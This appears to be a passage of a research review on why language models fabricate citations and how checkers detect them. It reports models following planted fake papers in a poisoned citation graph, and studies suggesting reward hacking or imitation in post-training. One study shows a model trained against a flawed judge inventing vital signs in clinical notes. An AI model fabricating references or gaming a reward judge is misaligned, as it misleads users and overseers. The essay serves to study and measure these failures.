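### When the retrieved record is fake

All of these methods depend on the search results being genuine. If an invented paper gets into an index, a model can select it, the search log will show that the model retrieved it, and its abstract may fully support the claim. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, planted invented papers in a real citation graph, and five recent models followed them in 51% to 99% of runs. A model that follows a fake paper may not cite it in a finished text, and in tests on older models, obvious fakes worked only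 about half as often as convincing ones. Still, the results give little reason to expect a model to notice a convincing fake by itself.

Fake records can also arise without an attacker. If an index creates a record from a fabricated reference in a published paper, a later search can return that record as if the work existed. A developer could probably exclude most of these records by accepting only those with a full text or a registered DOI. That rule would also exclude many older books and articles, so a model that can cite only what it retrieves could not cite them.

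## The case for checking references after the text is written

A developer can also check a model's references after it finishes writing. On this view, retraining the model is unnecessary because models fabricate citations mainly when someone asks for references, and software can remove the fakes afterwards. Checking works on text from any model, including commercial ones that users can't retrain, and on text that people wrote.

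The fullest statement of this view is Naser's March 2026 audit of ten commercial models. Naser concludes that fabrication is a response to certain prompts rather than a deep tendency of the models, and recommends managing it with better prompts and output checks.

### Do models fabricate only when asked?

Naser asked each model about 101 topics. In some prompts, Naser requested at least eight papers and told the model to cite only those it was confident existed. The answers contained 69,557 citations, and Naser's software matched 40,529 of them to a record in Crossref, OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar. The share of unmatched citations ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

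The claim that models fabricate citations only on request rests on the 3,030 answers that contained no formal citations. But the prompts for those answers included the instruction "Do NOT cite specific papers, authors, or references", and the question itself repeated the ban. The absence of citations therefore shows that the models followed an instruction. To find out whether they cite spontaneously, Naser would have had to ask the questions without mentioning sources.

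Even if this result were sound, training would still be necessary, because people who need sources have to ask for them. The audit also offers weak evidence that training helps. The share of unmatched references fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for the newer GPT-5-mini, or from 16.7% to 9.3% under a more lenient matching rule. GPT-5-mini gave fewer than half as many references, and Naser suggests that OpenAI may have trained it to cite only when confident.

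The audit gives better evidence for filtering. When only one model gave a title, it matched a real work 16.5% of the time. This rose to 87.4% when two models gave the same title and 95.6% when three or more did. Repeating a prompt also helped. Of the references that a model gave in at least two of three runs, 88.9% were real, against 28.6% of those it gave once. Neither filter needs a database, but both discard real papers that only one model gives, or that a model gives only occasionally, and those are probably the more obscure ones.

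### Spotting a fake from its text

Naser also trained a classifier to recognize fabricated references without looking them up. It uses 27 features of the text, such as the length of the title, the number of authors and whether there is a DOI. Its AUC is 0.876, which means that it gives the fabricated reference the higher score in about seven of every eight random pairs of one fabricated and one real reference. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5.

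When Naser trained the classifier on nine models and tested it on the tenth, the average AUC was 0.834. It was 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.672 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so a classifier can work well on most models and poorly on the one an author used.

Author lists were among the strongest cues. References labeled as hallucinated named slightly fewer authors and used "et al." in 5% of cases, compared with 22% for verified ones. The labels may explain part of this difference, because many of the "hallucinated" references were probably real, and an incomplete author list can lower a reference's matching score. The classifier may have partly learned to predict that score rather than whether the work exists.

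Surface cues were much weaker in HALLMARK, the benchmark by Kim and colleagues, where most fakes are real references with a detail changed. A simple classifier with eight features, including title length and number of authors, was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 54.2% for calling everything fake. Naser's classifier was right 79.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for calling everything real. Such a classifier is probably most useful for deciding which references to look up first.

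### Testing checkers with corrupted references

Researchers can test a checker by running it on a mix of corrupted and untouched references. In one of HALLMARK's examples, the paper title "Attention Is All You Need" becomes "Attention Is All You Want", and the other details stay the same. A checker's detection rate is the share of corrupted references it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of untouched references it flags.

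Li and colleagues used this method to test CiteTracer, a checker that sorts references into 12 codes under three verdicts:

| Verdict | Codes |
|---|---|
| Real | Exact match; harmless difference in formatting; author list shortened with "et al." |
| Potential | Nickname or variant spelling of an author's name; non-academic source, such as a blog post; volume, pages, publisher or location that no source records |
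| Hallucinated | Wrong title; wrong authors; wrong venue; wrong year; wrong DOI or other identifier; volume, pages, publisher or location that a source contradicts |

To check a reference, CiteTracer first looks in a store of references it has already verified, then follows any links in the reference, queries eight scholarly databases and finally searches the web. It stops when it finds enough evidence that the reference is real. It compares each detail using fixed rules and uses language models to judge the cases the rules can't settle. It marks ambiguous references as "potential" and sends them to a person.

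On 2,450 synthetic references, CiteTracer assigned the right code 97.1% of the time, counting the three "real" codes as one. It accepted only two of the 1,156 references in the "hallucinated" group, and it labeled 34 of 1,023 real references (3.3%) hallucinated. When it extracted the references from a PDF, false alarms rose to 69 of 1,015 (6.8%).

"Hallucinated" is a misleading label for most of that group. Only 200 of the 1,156 references have a wrong title. The other 956 have a real title and one wrong detail, so they are metadata errors. They can test whether a checker notices small mistakes, but they don't resemble most of the fakes found in papers. Kim and colleagues classified 72 fakes from published audits and found that 40 were complete inventions.

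Li and colleagues also tested CiteTracer on 957 fabrications that the organizers of two conferences had found in submissions. CiteTracer labeled 929 of them (97.1%) hallucinated and the other 28 "potential". The set contains no real references, so it can't be used to measure false alarms. It also leaves out any fakes that the organizers missed, which may be the hardest to detect.

*CiteAudit* does measure false alarms on references from actual manuscripts. Its own checker, which also searches the web and scholarly sources, caught 2,428 of 2,500 generated fakes, with 136 false alarms among 3,586 real references. On references from manuscripts, it caught 444 of 467 fakes, with 149 false alarms among 2,889 real ones. The same tests gave very different results for GPTZero, a commercial detector, and for two general-purpose models:

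| System | Generated set: fakes caught | Generated set: false alarms | Manuscripts: fakes caught | Manuscripts: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |

GPT-5.2 raised no false alarms on the first test, so an editor who relied on that test would have expected every flag to be correct. On the manuscripts, it raised 1,379 false alarms, and about four in five of its flags were wrong.

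*CiteAudit* argues that its generated fakes are realistic because GPTZero caught the same share of them as of natural ones. This is reasonable evidence that the fakes are realistic, but GPTZero's false alarms nearly tripled between the two sets. The real references in the generated set came from clean database records, whereas references in manuscripts are often incomplete or oddly formatted. A benchmark therefore needs realistic examples of real references as much as realistic fakes.

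### When most of the flagged references are real

HALLMARK compares 13 checkers on the same references. The 12 language models all received the same prompt and had no access to search. The lowest false-alarm rate was 4.3%, for a program that only tests DOIs and caught 21.8% of fake references. The highest was 70.2%, for DeepSeek-V3.2.

False alarm rates matter because fabricated references are rare in most lists. Suppose an editor runs Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1,000 references, of which 20 are fabricated. In HALLMARK's main test, this model caught 91.6% of fabricated references and wrongly flagged 16.1% of real ones. At those rates, it would flag about 18 of the 20 fabrications and about 158 of the 980 real references. About 90% of the 176 flagged references would be real.

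In general, if a share *p* of references is fabricated, and the checker has detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*, the share of flagged references that are real is

$$\frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p)+dp}$$

The table applies this formula to three fabrication rates. Linardon and colleagues found a rate of about 20% when GPT-4o wrote literature reviews. Kim and colleagues use 2% as a realistic figure for conference papers, though 0.4% is closer to Zhao and colleagues' estimate for arXiv in August 2025.

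| Checker | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Flags that are real, at 20% fabricated | At 2% | At 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit, on manuscripts | 95.1% | 5.2% | 18% | 73% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 30% | 84% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 41% | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 66% | 96% | 99% |

A filter's flags are therefore most reliable when the writing model fabricates many references. If a chatbot writes 50 references from memory and ten are fabricated, a checker with CiteAudit's error rates would remove nine or ten of the fakes and about two real papers. Most users would accept that, and nobody would need to review the flags. On a list with very few fakes, automatic deletion would remove far more real references than fabricated ones, so someone has to review each flag.

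Access to search doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 query several databases, its detection rate rose to 96.7%, but its false-alarm rate rose to 47.8%. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database lacked it. A two-stage system did much better. A rule-based program, bibtex-updater, settled about four fifths of the references, and a language model with search examined only the rest. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the second stage, the system caught 99.0% of fakes with a false-alarm rate of 3.7%. Kim and colleagues treat this result as an upper bound because they developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark.

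HALLMARK's additional test sets show how much false-alarm rates depend on the references. On machine learning papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's rate rose from 41.1% to 75.9%. Most of the models, including GPT-5.1, tended to treat unfamiliar papers as fake, but Claude Opus 4.7's rate stayed at about 7%. Another set contains 341 ChatGPT-written references to journal articles from many disciplines, which researchers checked by hand. GPT-5.1 with access to bibtex-updater had a false-alarm rate of 4.5% on this set, compared with 47.0% on the main set.

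Kim and colleagues recommend choosing a checker according to who will deal with its mistakes. A conference with few fabrications and little reviewer time needs a low false-alarm rate, even if some fakes get through. An author checking a manuscript before submission can accept more false alarms to miss fewer fakes, since each false alarm takes only a short search to dismiss. In every case, they advise having a person check each flagged reference, because a flag is in effect an accusation against a named author.

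### Screening at conferences

The machine learning conference ICLR screened its 2026 submissions with an automated system that extracted the references from each paper and checked them against several databases and the web (ICLR, 2026). The organizers report a "significant false positive rate" but don't give the figure. For example, the system would flag a reference if the authors had translated a foreign title into English.

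Area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, checked the flagged references first. The program chairs then checked them all again by hand, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper. They rejected every paper with a confirmed fabrication and allowed authors to appeal. Li and colleagues' dataset includes 647 of these papers, about 3% of the 19,525 submissions. Screening on this scale was feasible, but the software only reduced how much people had to read.

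ACL, a leading conference on computational linguistics, found fabrications much later, during final checks on papers it had already accepted for 2026. Software and then human experts identified more than 100 papers with references to nonexistent works. The chairs rejected them all, acknowledging that some authors might already have made travel plans, and authors had to resubmit through the normal process. Checking before acceptance would have spared them this reversal and any wasted travel costs. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) recommends that students run such checks before submitting a dissertation, as they would a plagiarism check, and that a person review whatever the software flags.

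### The reply from supporters of training

Those who favor training argue that a filter often acts after someone has relied on the text. The ACL papers had passed peer review before anyone caught the fabricated citations, and a person who asks a chatbot a medical question may act on the answer without checking it. Deleting a fabricated reference also leaves the claim it was supposed to support without a source, so the writer has to find a real one or remove the claim.

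A developer can check references before the user sees the answer, as Rao and colleagues' models did with web addresses, but this slows the answer down. CiteAudit takes about 11 seconds to check ten references, which is tolerable for a long report but annoying in a conversation. Checking this way also leaves unsupported citations in place.

Supporters of training also argue that surface cues may vanish once a developer trains a model against them. A model rewarded for getting past Naser's classifier could learn to list more authors and add "et al." without recalling any more papers. No published experiment appears to have trained a writing model against such a classifier and then measured whether the classifier still works.

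The closest evidence is indirect. Naboulsi trained a preference model, which scores answers by how desirable they seem, using only surface features of citations, not whether the cited works exist. The model favored text from post-trained models, mainly because that text contained more citations. A reward based on surface features could therefore encourage a model to cite more, whether or not the references are real.

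HALLMARK's data suggest that cues can also weaken without any such reward. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 94% of the faulty references written by GPT-3.5 but only 58% of those written by GPT-4. Part of the gap arises because GPT-4 invented fewer works and more often attached the wrong authors to real ones.

The worry about vanishing cues applies mainly to classifiers that developers use in training. A developer who keeps a classifier out of training puts no direct pressure on the model to evade it. Database lookups are also less exposed to this problem because they don't depend on how convincing a reference looks.

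## Do models invent references from ignorance or because training taught them to?

The two explanations call for different remedies. If a model invents references only because it doesn't know the real ones, developers should give it search or train a larger model on more of the literature. If training has taught it to supply a reference whenever one seems welcome, a larger model may still do this, and developers would have to change the sample answers or rewards used in training. Both explanations can be true of one model, so the choice of remedy depends on how much each contributes.

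Ignorance is clearly part of the cause, since models without search fabricate more references in fields where they have seen less of the literature. But ignorance doesn't explain why a model invents a paper instead of answering "I don't know."

### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots without web search for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. DeepSeek's answer was "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", from Harvard in 2005. The real dissertation is *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning*, from Carnegie Mellon in 2001. ChatGPT and Llama also got the title and year wrong.

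Their explanation begins with the base model. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a base model whose probabilities fit the data should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Bibliographic details are similar, because nobody can deduce a paper's authors or page numbers from its subject. This half of the argument, which is about ignorance, applies only to base models, since post-training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" to every unfamiliar question.

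The other half explains why post-training usually doesn't. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If the model's best guess is right with probability *p*, the expected scores are

$$\text{guess: } p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot 0=p$$
$$\text{abstain: } 0$$

If a benchmark scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer, guessing scores better on average than abstaining whenever *p*, the probability that the guess is right, is above zero. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this kind of scoring, while the tenth may give partial credit for abstaining. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better on average when the search finds nothing convincing. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) makes the same point about the rewards used to train search agents.

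Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, so that guessing raises the expected score only if *p* is above *t*. (TruthRL's penalty of one point corresponds to a threshold of 50%.) *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a model could still misjudge its own chance of being right.

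Experiments on short factual questions support the argument. In Wei and colleagues' TruthRL experiments, models stopped abstaining when the reward scored abstentions the same as wrong answers, and *KARL* (2026) reports the same effect. By contrast, in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen3-8B rarely abstained until the researchers gave admissions of uncertainty the same reward as correct answers. It then abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, while its overall accuracy fell by less than 15% of its earlier level.

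This argument has two gaps as an explanation of fabricated references. First, the scoring of public tests affects a model only if its developers train it to do well on them, and Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much developers do this. (Kalai's co-author Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.) Second, the scoring assumes a grader who knows the right answer. A model that has never seen a paper has almost no chance of guessing its details, so an invented reference would score almost nothing. The incentive to invent is strong only if the grader doesn't check references, because a fake one then scores as well as a real one.

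### Naboulsi's questions and models

That second possibility is a form of reward hacking, and Naboulsi designed a study to test for it. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, which means publishing the hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting any answers. The 900 questions cover US federal case law, scientific papers and medical research, with 100 questions of each type in each field:

- Well known: the work exists and many others cite it (at least 1,000 in the case of scientific papers).
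- Obscure but real: the work exists but has only 2 to 49 citations.
- Unanswerable: no such work exists, as far as Naboulsi could find.

A model is unlikely to know the answer to an obscure question or an unanswerable one, so its ignorance should be about the same for both, but only the obscure question has a true reference. Naboulsi predicted that if post-training rewards the appearance of scholarship, fabrication would rise fastest on the obscure questions.

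The twelve models come from three families, each with a base model and three later training stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a final release. Two families start from Meta's Llama 3.1, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, and continue with Tülu 3, a training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. Their final releases come after reinforcement learning. The third family is the institute's OLMo 2, at 13 billion parameters.

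Every model answered every question under four prompts, which produced 43,200 answers with 40,840 citations. Index lookups and a language model with web search judged whether the cited works exist. An answer counts as fabricated if at least one of its citations is fabricated, and an answer without citations counts as honest. The judge makes enough mistakes that the differences between groups are more reliable than the rates.

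### Fabrication rose because models cited more often

The registered prediction failed because the odds of fabrication rose about as fast on well-known questions as on obscure ones, and more slowly on unanswerable ones. On obscure questions, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% at the final stage. Each stage of training multiplied the odds of fabrication by about 2.4, and the extra factor for obscure questions was 1.09 (95% interval 0.98 to 1.21). The odds rose more slowly on unanswerable questions perhaps because the rate was already high.

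The failure is weaker evidence about reward hacking than it seems. If nobody checks references, a fake earns the same reward whether or not a real paper exists, so it's unclear why reward hacking would make the rise steepest on obscure questions. Ignorance does predict a steeper rise on obscure questions than on well-known ones, because a model that starts citing more should often get famous works right. Finding that pattern would therefore not have singled out reward hacking as the cause.

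Comparing the models' citation rates with their fabrication rates is more revealing. The table averages the three families over all questions and prompts. The last column is calculated from the counts in Naboulsi's paper, which does not report it.

| Stage | Answers with any citation | Answers with a fabricated citation | Fabricated share of answers that cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15% | 7% | 48% |
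| Supervised fine-tuning | 61% | 33% | 53% |
| DPO | 80% | 47% | 58% |
| Final release | 80% | 47% | 59% |

Base models rarely fabricate because they rarely cite. When they do cite, about half of their answers contain a fake. Post-training made citing about five times as common but made citing answers only slightly more likely to contain a fake. If that likelihood (the last column) had stayed at 48%, the share of all answers containing a fake would still have reached 38%. Answers from later stages also contain more citations (1.7 on average, against 1.3), which gives each answer more chances to include a fake and could explain much of the remaining rise.

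The share in the last column rose from 44% to 65% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but it stayed at 48% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and rose only from 62% to 63% for OLMo 2. The two Llama families share a recipe and differ in size, so the final gap between 48% and 65% suggests that knowledge matters. The larger model cited slightly more often and was wrong less often.

Nearly two thirds of the rise in fabrication came at supervised fine-tuning, and almost all the rest came at DPO. The last stage, which is reinforcement learning in the two Tülu 3 families, added almost nothing. Reward hacking doesn't easily explain the rise at supervised fine-tuning, because the model only imitates sample answers at that stage and earns no reward.

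### Asking for citations

One of the four prompts was the question alone. Another added a request for "at least two academic citations". A third said that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation. The last asked for at least three substantive paragraphs and didn't mention sources, to check whether a request for citations matters only because it makes answers longer.

Asking for citations raised the fabrication rate in post-trained models from 34.2% of answers to 73.7%. Under the original judging procedure, before Naboulsi corrected a fault in it, the rate rose from 31.7% to 57.2%. In the base models, it fell from 9.0% to 0.8% because they mostly stopped citing anything. When post-trained models were asked for a long answer instead, the rate was about 45%, 28 points lower than with the citation request. The gap was 13 points under the original procedure. Length alone therefore can't explain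 the effect.

The results by type of question are more complicated. These are percentages of answers with a fabricated citation, for all twelve models together:

| Question type | Question alone | Citations requested | Uncertainty allowed | Long answer requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 16.2 | 44.9 | 11.4 | 13.8 |
| Obscure but real | 29.4 | 50.9 | 8.2 | 30.3 |
| Unanswerable | 55.0 | 60.8 | 13.9 | 68.1 |

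On well-known questions, the citation request nearly tripled the fabrication rate. A likely reason is that the prompt requires two references. A model that can cite the famous paper still has to produce a second reference, and one fake is enough for the answer to count as fabricated.

Requesting a long answer made almost no difference on questions about real works, but on unanswerable questions it led to more fabrication than requesting citations did. This is partly because the base models stop citing when asked for citations. But the order is the same for post-trained models alone. In Naboulsi's fitted model, the request for length multiplied their odds of fabrication on unanswerable questions by about 3.4, and the request for citations multiplied them by about 2.4. The length control therefore rules out verbosity as the explanation for real works but not for works that don't exist.

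The "uncertainty allowed" column is the best evidence that ignorance doesn't fully explain invented references. Changing the prompt can't alter what a model knows, yet fabrication on unanswerable questions fell from 55% to 14%. The models could avoid most of these inventions but didn't do so by default. The share of answers with any citation also fell, from 68% to 32%, and some of the missing citations may have been real.

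### Three more models and an exception

After the main analysis, Naboulsi noticed that the study had used only 12 of the 23 models in the registered plan. This gave it a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size, below the required 80%. Naboulsi then added three models from the original list, and set the rule for choosing them before generating any of their answers. They were Meta's own post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B, and the base and post-trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

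With fifteen models, the chance of detection rose to 83%, or 69% under the stricter standard for testing several hypotheses. The prediction failed again. The extra factor for obscure questions was 0.93 (95% interval 0.86 to 1.01), so if anything the rate rose slightly more slowly on obscure questions than on well-known ones. The effect of asking for citations barely changed in the post-trained models, where it raised the rate from 35.2% to 74.9%.

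The new base model didn't behave like the other three:

| Base model | Question alone | Citations requested |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 47.8% | 71.7% |

Naboulsi doesn't know why Qwen2.5-72B fabricates like a post-trained model. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that Qwen2.5 base models answer questions like chatbots without any special formatting, and suggests that Alibaba may have included question-and-answer text in the pretraining of the mathematical versions. If the general model was also trained on such text, it could have learned to answer with references before post-training began, without any reward. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would fit the large rise at supervised fine-tuning, where models also learn from examples of answers.

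### A judge that never checks

Naboulsi used a preference model limited to surface features to test whether a careless judge would favor answers with more fabrications. This simple scoring program was trained on 14,400 answers from the Tülu 3 families and used four features: the number of citations, their format, how plausible the author names looked, and how plausible the venues looked. Naboulsi then gave it 3,600 pairs of OLMo 2 answers, each with one answer from the base model and one from the final release.

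The program preferred the final release in 86% of pairs, almost entirely because those answers cited more. When Naboulsi kept only the 904 pairs with equal numbers of citations, the preference fell to 51.6%. The program had no preference in 856 of those pairs, presumably in most cases because neither answer cited anything. It preferred the final release in 38 of the other 48. Plausible-looking details may therefore have some effect on its preference, but 48 pairs are too few to say how much.

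The 86% is weaker evidence than it looks because half of the training answers came from post-trained models, and the program apparently learned to treat those as the preferred ones. If so, the test shows that counting citations is enough to tell post-trained answers from base-model answers, even in a new family, but not that the people or reward models involved in real training have the same preference.

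The voters in *Search Arena* favored answers with more citations, but the researchers whose votes Hou and colleagues analyzed slightly preferred fewer. Hou and colleagues also had four language models judge the same answers. Skywork-Critic, the only one trained as a reward model, was 12.8 percentage points less likely to choose an answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival. Llama 3.3 was 2.1 points less likely, and the other two showed no clear preference. So a reward model doesn't necessarily favor more citations. However, every answer in these comparisons had at least one citation, whereas in most of the OLMo 2 pairs only one answer had any, and a judge could dislike long strings of citations but still prefer some to none.

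### Weighing the explanations

The evidence fits a combination of ignorance and learned habit. Post-training made the models far more likely to offer a reference, and their limited knowledge made many of those references false. This would explain why answers with citations were nearly as unreliable before post-training as after, why the larger Llama did better than the smaller one, and why a sentence permitting uncertainty prevented most fabrications on unanswerable questions.

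It is less clear what taught models this habit. Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven", and a simpler explanation is that post-trained models have learned to follow instructions. Such a model will supply two references on request, whether or not it can produce two real ones, and will hold back when the prompt says that uncertainty is better than a wrong citation. Instruction-following explains less well why post-trained models fabricated references in 34% of answers when the prompt contained only the question, although a question about a particular paper or case is already close to a request for a reference.

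Models may also invent references through imitation. If the sample answers in supervised fine-tuning often contain references, the model may learn that good answers have them without learning that the writer knew the works cited. Wei and colleagues saw a similar effect on short questions, where fine-tuning on correct answers led to more wrong answers. Rewards could still be an indirect cause, for example if the sample answers came from an older model that had been rewarded for citing.

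A reward could most plausibly have acted directly during DPO, which accounts for about a third of the rise in fabrication. But the share of answers with citations also rose at that stage, and the data can't show whether answers were preferred because of their citations or because they were better in other ways.

Changing the reward alone could therefore leave much of the habit in place. Some of the sample answers should also show a model giving two references when asked for five, or none when it knows none.

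### The experiment that would decide

Naboulsi compared finished models and did not vary their training. Testing whether rewards cause fabrication would require training copies of one model with different rewards and keeping everything else the same.

The closest existing experiment concerns medical notes. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B with DPO to write clinical notes from transcripts of doctor-patient conversations. Another language model judged how complete each note was. It gave higher scores to notes with vital signs such as blood pressure, so it overrated notes in which Qwen3-4B had invented the readings.

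The researchers made two revised versions of the judge's instructions, each based on eight notes with trusted scores. For one version they used typical notes from the untrained model, which rarely contained invented readings. For the other they used a sampling method that favors notes the original judge might overrate. They then trained the same model against each version and counted notes with three or more invented vital signs:

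| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality according to a stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained with the judge revised on typical notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained with the judge revised on risky notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The 19.8% and 1.0% figures are averages over three runs. Differences in knowledge can't explain the gap, because the model and the transcripts were the same. A flawed reward can therefore teach a model to invent details, and a small correction to the reward can prevent it. However, the trusted scores came from a language model instead of physicians, and inventing a blood pressure reading differs from inventing a paper.

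An equivalent experiment on references could simply reward one copy of a model for every citation, real or not. Fabrication would almost certainly rise, but that would show only that such a reward can do harm, not that ordinary training contains one. It would be more informative to alter an ordinary training run. The Allen Institute publishes the training data for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, so a researcher could start from one base model and train four versions:

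| Version | Sample answers | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Neutral preferences | Unchanged | Only pairs in which both answers have the same number of citations |
| Verified examples | Fabricated references removed, some abstentions added | Unchanged |
| Both changes | As in "verified examples" | As in "neutral preferences" |

Each version would need the same number of training examples and several runs. The researcher could then put Naboulsi's questions to all four versions, with and without a request for citations. The researcher could count real references as well as fabricated ones, because otherwise a model that stopped citing would look like a success.

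If neutral preferences lowered fabrication, the preference for citing would be a cause, as the reward-hacking explanation predicts. If only the verified examples lowered it, imitation would be the better explanation. If all four versions fabricated equally often when asked for citations, general obedience would be enough to explain it. The remedy would then be to teach models when to comply only in part.

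Before training any models, researchers could count the references in the existing sample answers, check whether the cited works exist, and see whether the preferred answers in the DPO pairs cite more than the rejected ones. If the preferred answers don't cite more, preference training is an unlikely source of the habit of inventing references.

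## Can a reference checker be trusted as a training target?

People who favor rewarding a model for citing references that exist regard looking them up in an index as an objective signal. Goyal writes that a deterministic checker "cannot be spoofed by stylistic plausibility". Critics reply that the lookup only tests whether a work is in the index. Both are right, because the lookup ignores how convincing a reference sounds but rejects a real work missing from the index every time the model cites it. The damage depends on coverage, the share of a field's real works that the index contains.

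### The same answers checked against two indexes

*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested the effect of coverage by scoring the same answers against two versions of one index. The index, which is also used for Citation Grounding DPO, is a graph of the laws that Ukrainian courts cite. An answer's score is the share of its statute citations that appear in the graph.

Four commercial models each answered 100 questions about Ukrainian law, with instructions to cite specific articles. The sparse version of the graph, from May 2026, had about 467,000 citation records. The dense version, built from the same court registry ten weeks later, had 331 million. These are the average scores:

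| Model | Sparse graph | Dense graph |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.5% | 99.7% |
| Mistral Pixtral Large | 82.3% | 99.8% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 82.2% | 99.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 79.1% | 98.9% |

The apparent fabrication rate fell from 15–21% of citations to 0.1–1.1%, although the answers were identical. Claude dropped from first place to third, and Nova Pro rose from third to first.

Ovcharov compared flagged citations with a separate registry of statute texts to find out which graph was right. For the sparse graph, the citations checked came from a fifth system, a legal chatbot with search that Ovcharov had left out of the comparison because it searches the same court decisions. All 54 of its flagged citations were real, including six consecutive Customs Code articles on customs offenses that it had cited in answer to a question on that subject. For the other four models, the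 evidence is the dense graph itself, which lacks only four of their 1,654 citations, while the sparse graph lacks 386.

Two of those four citations are clearly fabricated, because they give article numbers beyond the end of the code. One is to Article 393 of the Housing Code, which stops at 193. The third is to a real article that no decision in the graph cites. Ovcharov couldn't classify the fourth, to Article 261 of the Labour Code. That code runs to Article 265, but no edition in the registry contains Article 261, perhaps because parliament repealed it. The dense graph may also accept some fabricated citations, because it lists 356 constitutional articles and the Constitution's numbering stops at 161.

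### Why the sparse graph favored familiar laws

The two graphs also differed in the types of law they covered, so Ovcharov took random samples of the dense graph to isolate the effect of size. If a sample keeps a fraction *p* of the records, a statute that courts cite *k* times appears in it with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The sparse graph had roughly 0.15% as many records as the dense one. At that size, an article with 1,000 citations has about a 78% chance of appearing, and one with 100 has about a 14% chance. A sample of this size predicted the four models' sparse scores to within 1.8 percentage points on average, without any information about the models. The low scores therefore mostly reflected how often courts cite each article. Nova Pro scored 46% on family law against the sparse graph and 100% against the dense one.

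Ovcharov then resampled the 100 questions 5,000 times to test whether the models differed by more than chance. No pair differed reliably at any graph size. Ovcharov concludes that this kind of score can't be both valid and able to rank models, because a sparse graph measures coverage and a dense one gives every model a nearly perfect score. That conclusion is too general, because these four models rarely invented an article number and so differed little, and more questions might have separated them. A dense graph could easily distinguish a model that fabricates most of its references from one that doesn't.

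### A lookup compared with a human reader

Naboulsi's study of post-training provides similar evidence for academic, medical and US legal citations. Its lookup searched five databases and classified each citation as real, fabricated or unverifiable. In a blind check of 50 citations, the lookup matched Naboulsi's labels on only 46%. When a language model with web search reviewed every citation the lookup hadn't confirmed, agreement rose to 96%.

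That sample was easy, because 88% of the citations were real and a program that called everything real would have scored 88%. Naboulsi therefore labeled 150 more citations, including many more fabrications. On this sample, the lookup and judge together had a weighted accuracy of 71.9%, against 54.6% for calling everything real. Their reliability depended on how they had reached the verdict:

| Verdict | Confirmed by hand |
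|---|---|
| The judge overruled the lookup and called the citation real | 43 of 45 |
| The judge called the citation fabricated | 48 of 60 |
| The lookup called the citation real, so the judge never saw it | 12 of 20 |

Because of the last result, Naboulsi had the judge review 6,852 citations that the lookup had accepted. The judge classified 26.8% of them as fabricated. This is the fault that Naboulsi corrected in the judging procedure. In an earlier pilot with one of Anthropic's Claude Haiku models, only 4.3% of accepted citations had failed such a review. Naboulsi doesn't know why the rates differ, but suggests that open-weight models may more often attach a real identifier to the wrong work. A checker tested on one model's references may therefore be much less accurate on another's. Its accuracy could also fall during a single training run, since training changes the references a model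 writes.

The judge's verdicts also drifted while it worked through 31,980 citations:

| Citations, in order | Real | Fabricated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 16,500 | 46.4% | 36.9% | 16.7% |
| Next 7,500 | 37.1% | 49.1% | 13.8% |
| Last 7,980 | 43.2% | 49.8% | 7.1% |

The mix of questions and models hardly changed between these periods. In the middle period, the share of verdicts that the judge reached without a recorded search rose from 1.6% to 12.9%. That share later returned to normal, but the share of "fabricated" verdicts stayed high. Naboulsi had the judge review 500 of the earlier citations again and found no sign that the drift favored any of the prompts, though the sample was too small to rule out such a bias. In a training run, the same drift could earn a reference a reward one week and a penalty the next.

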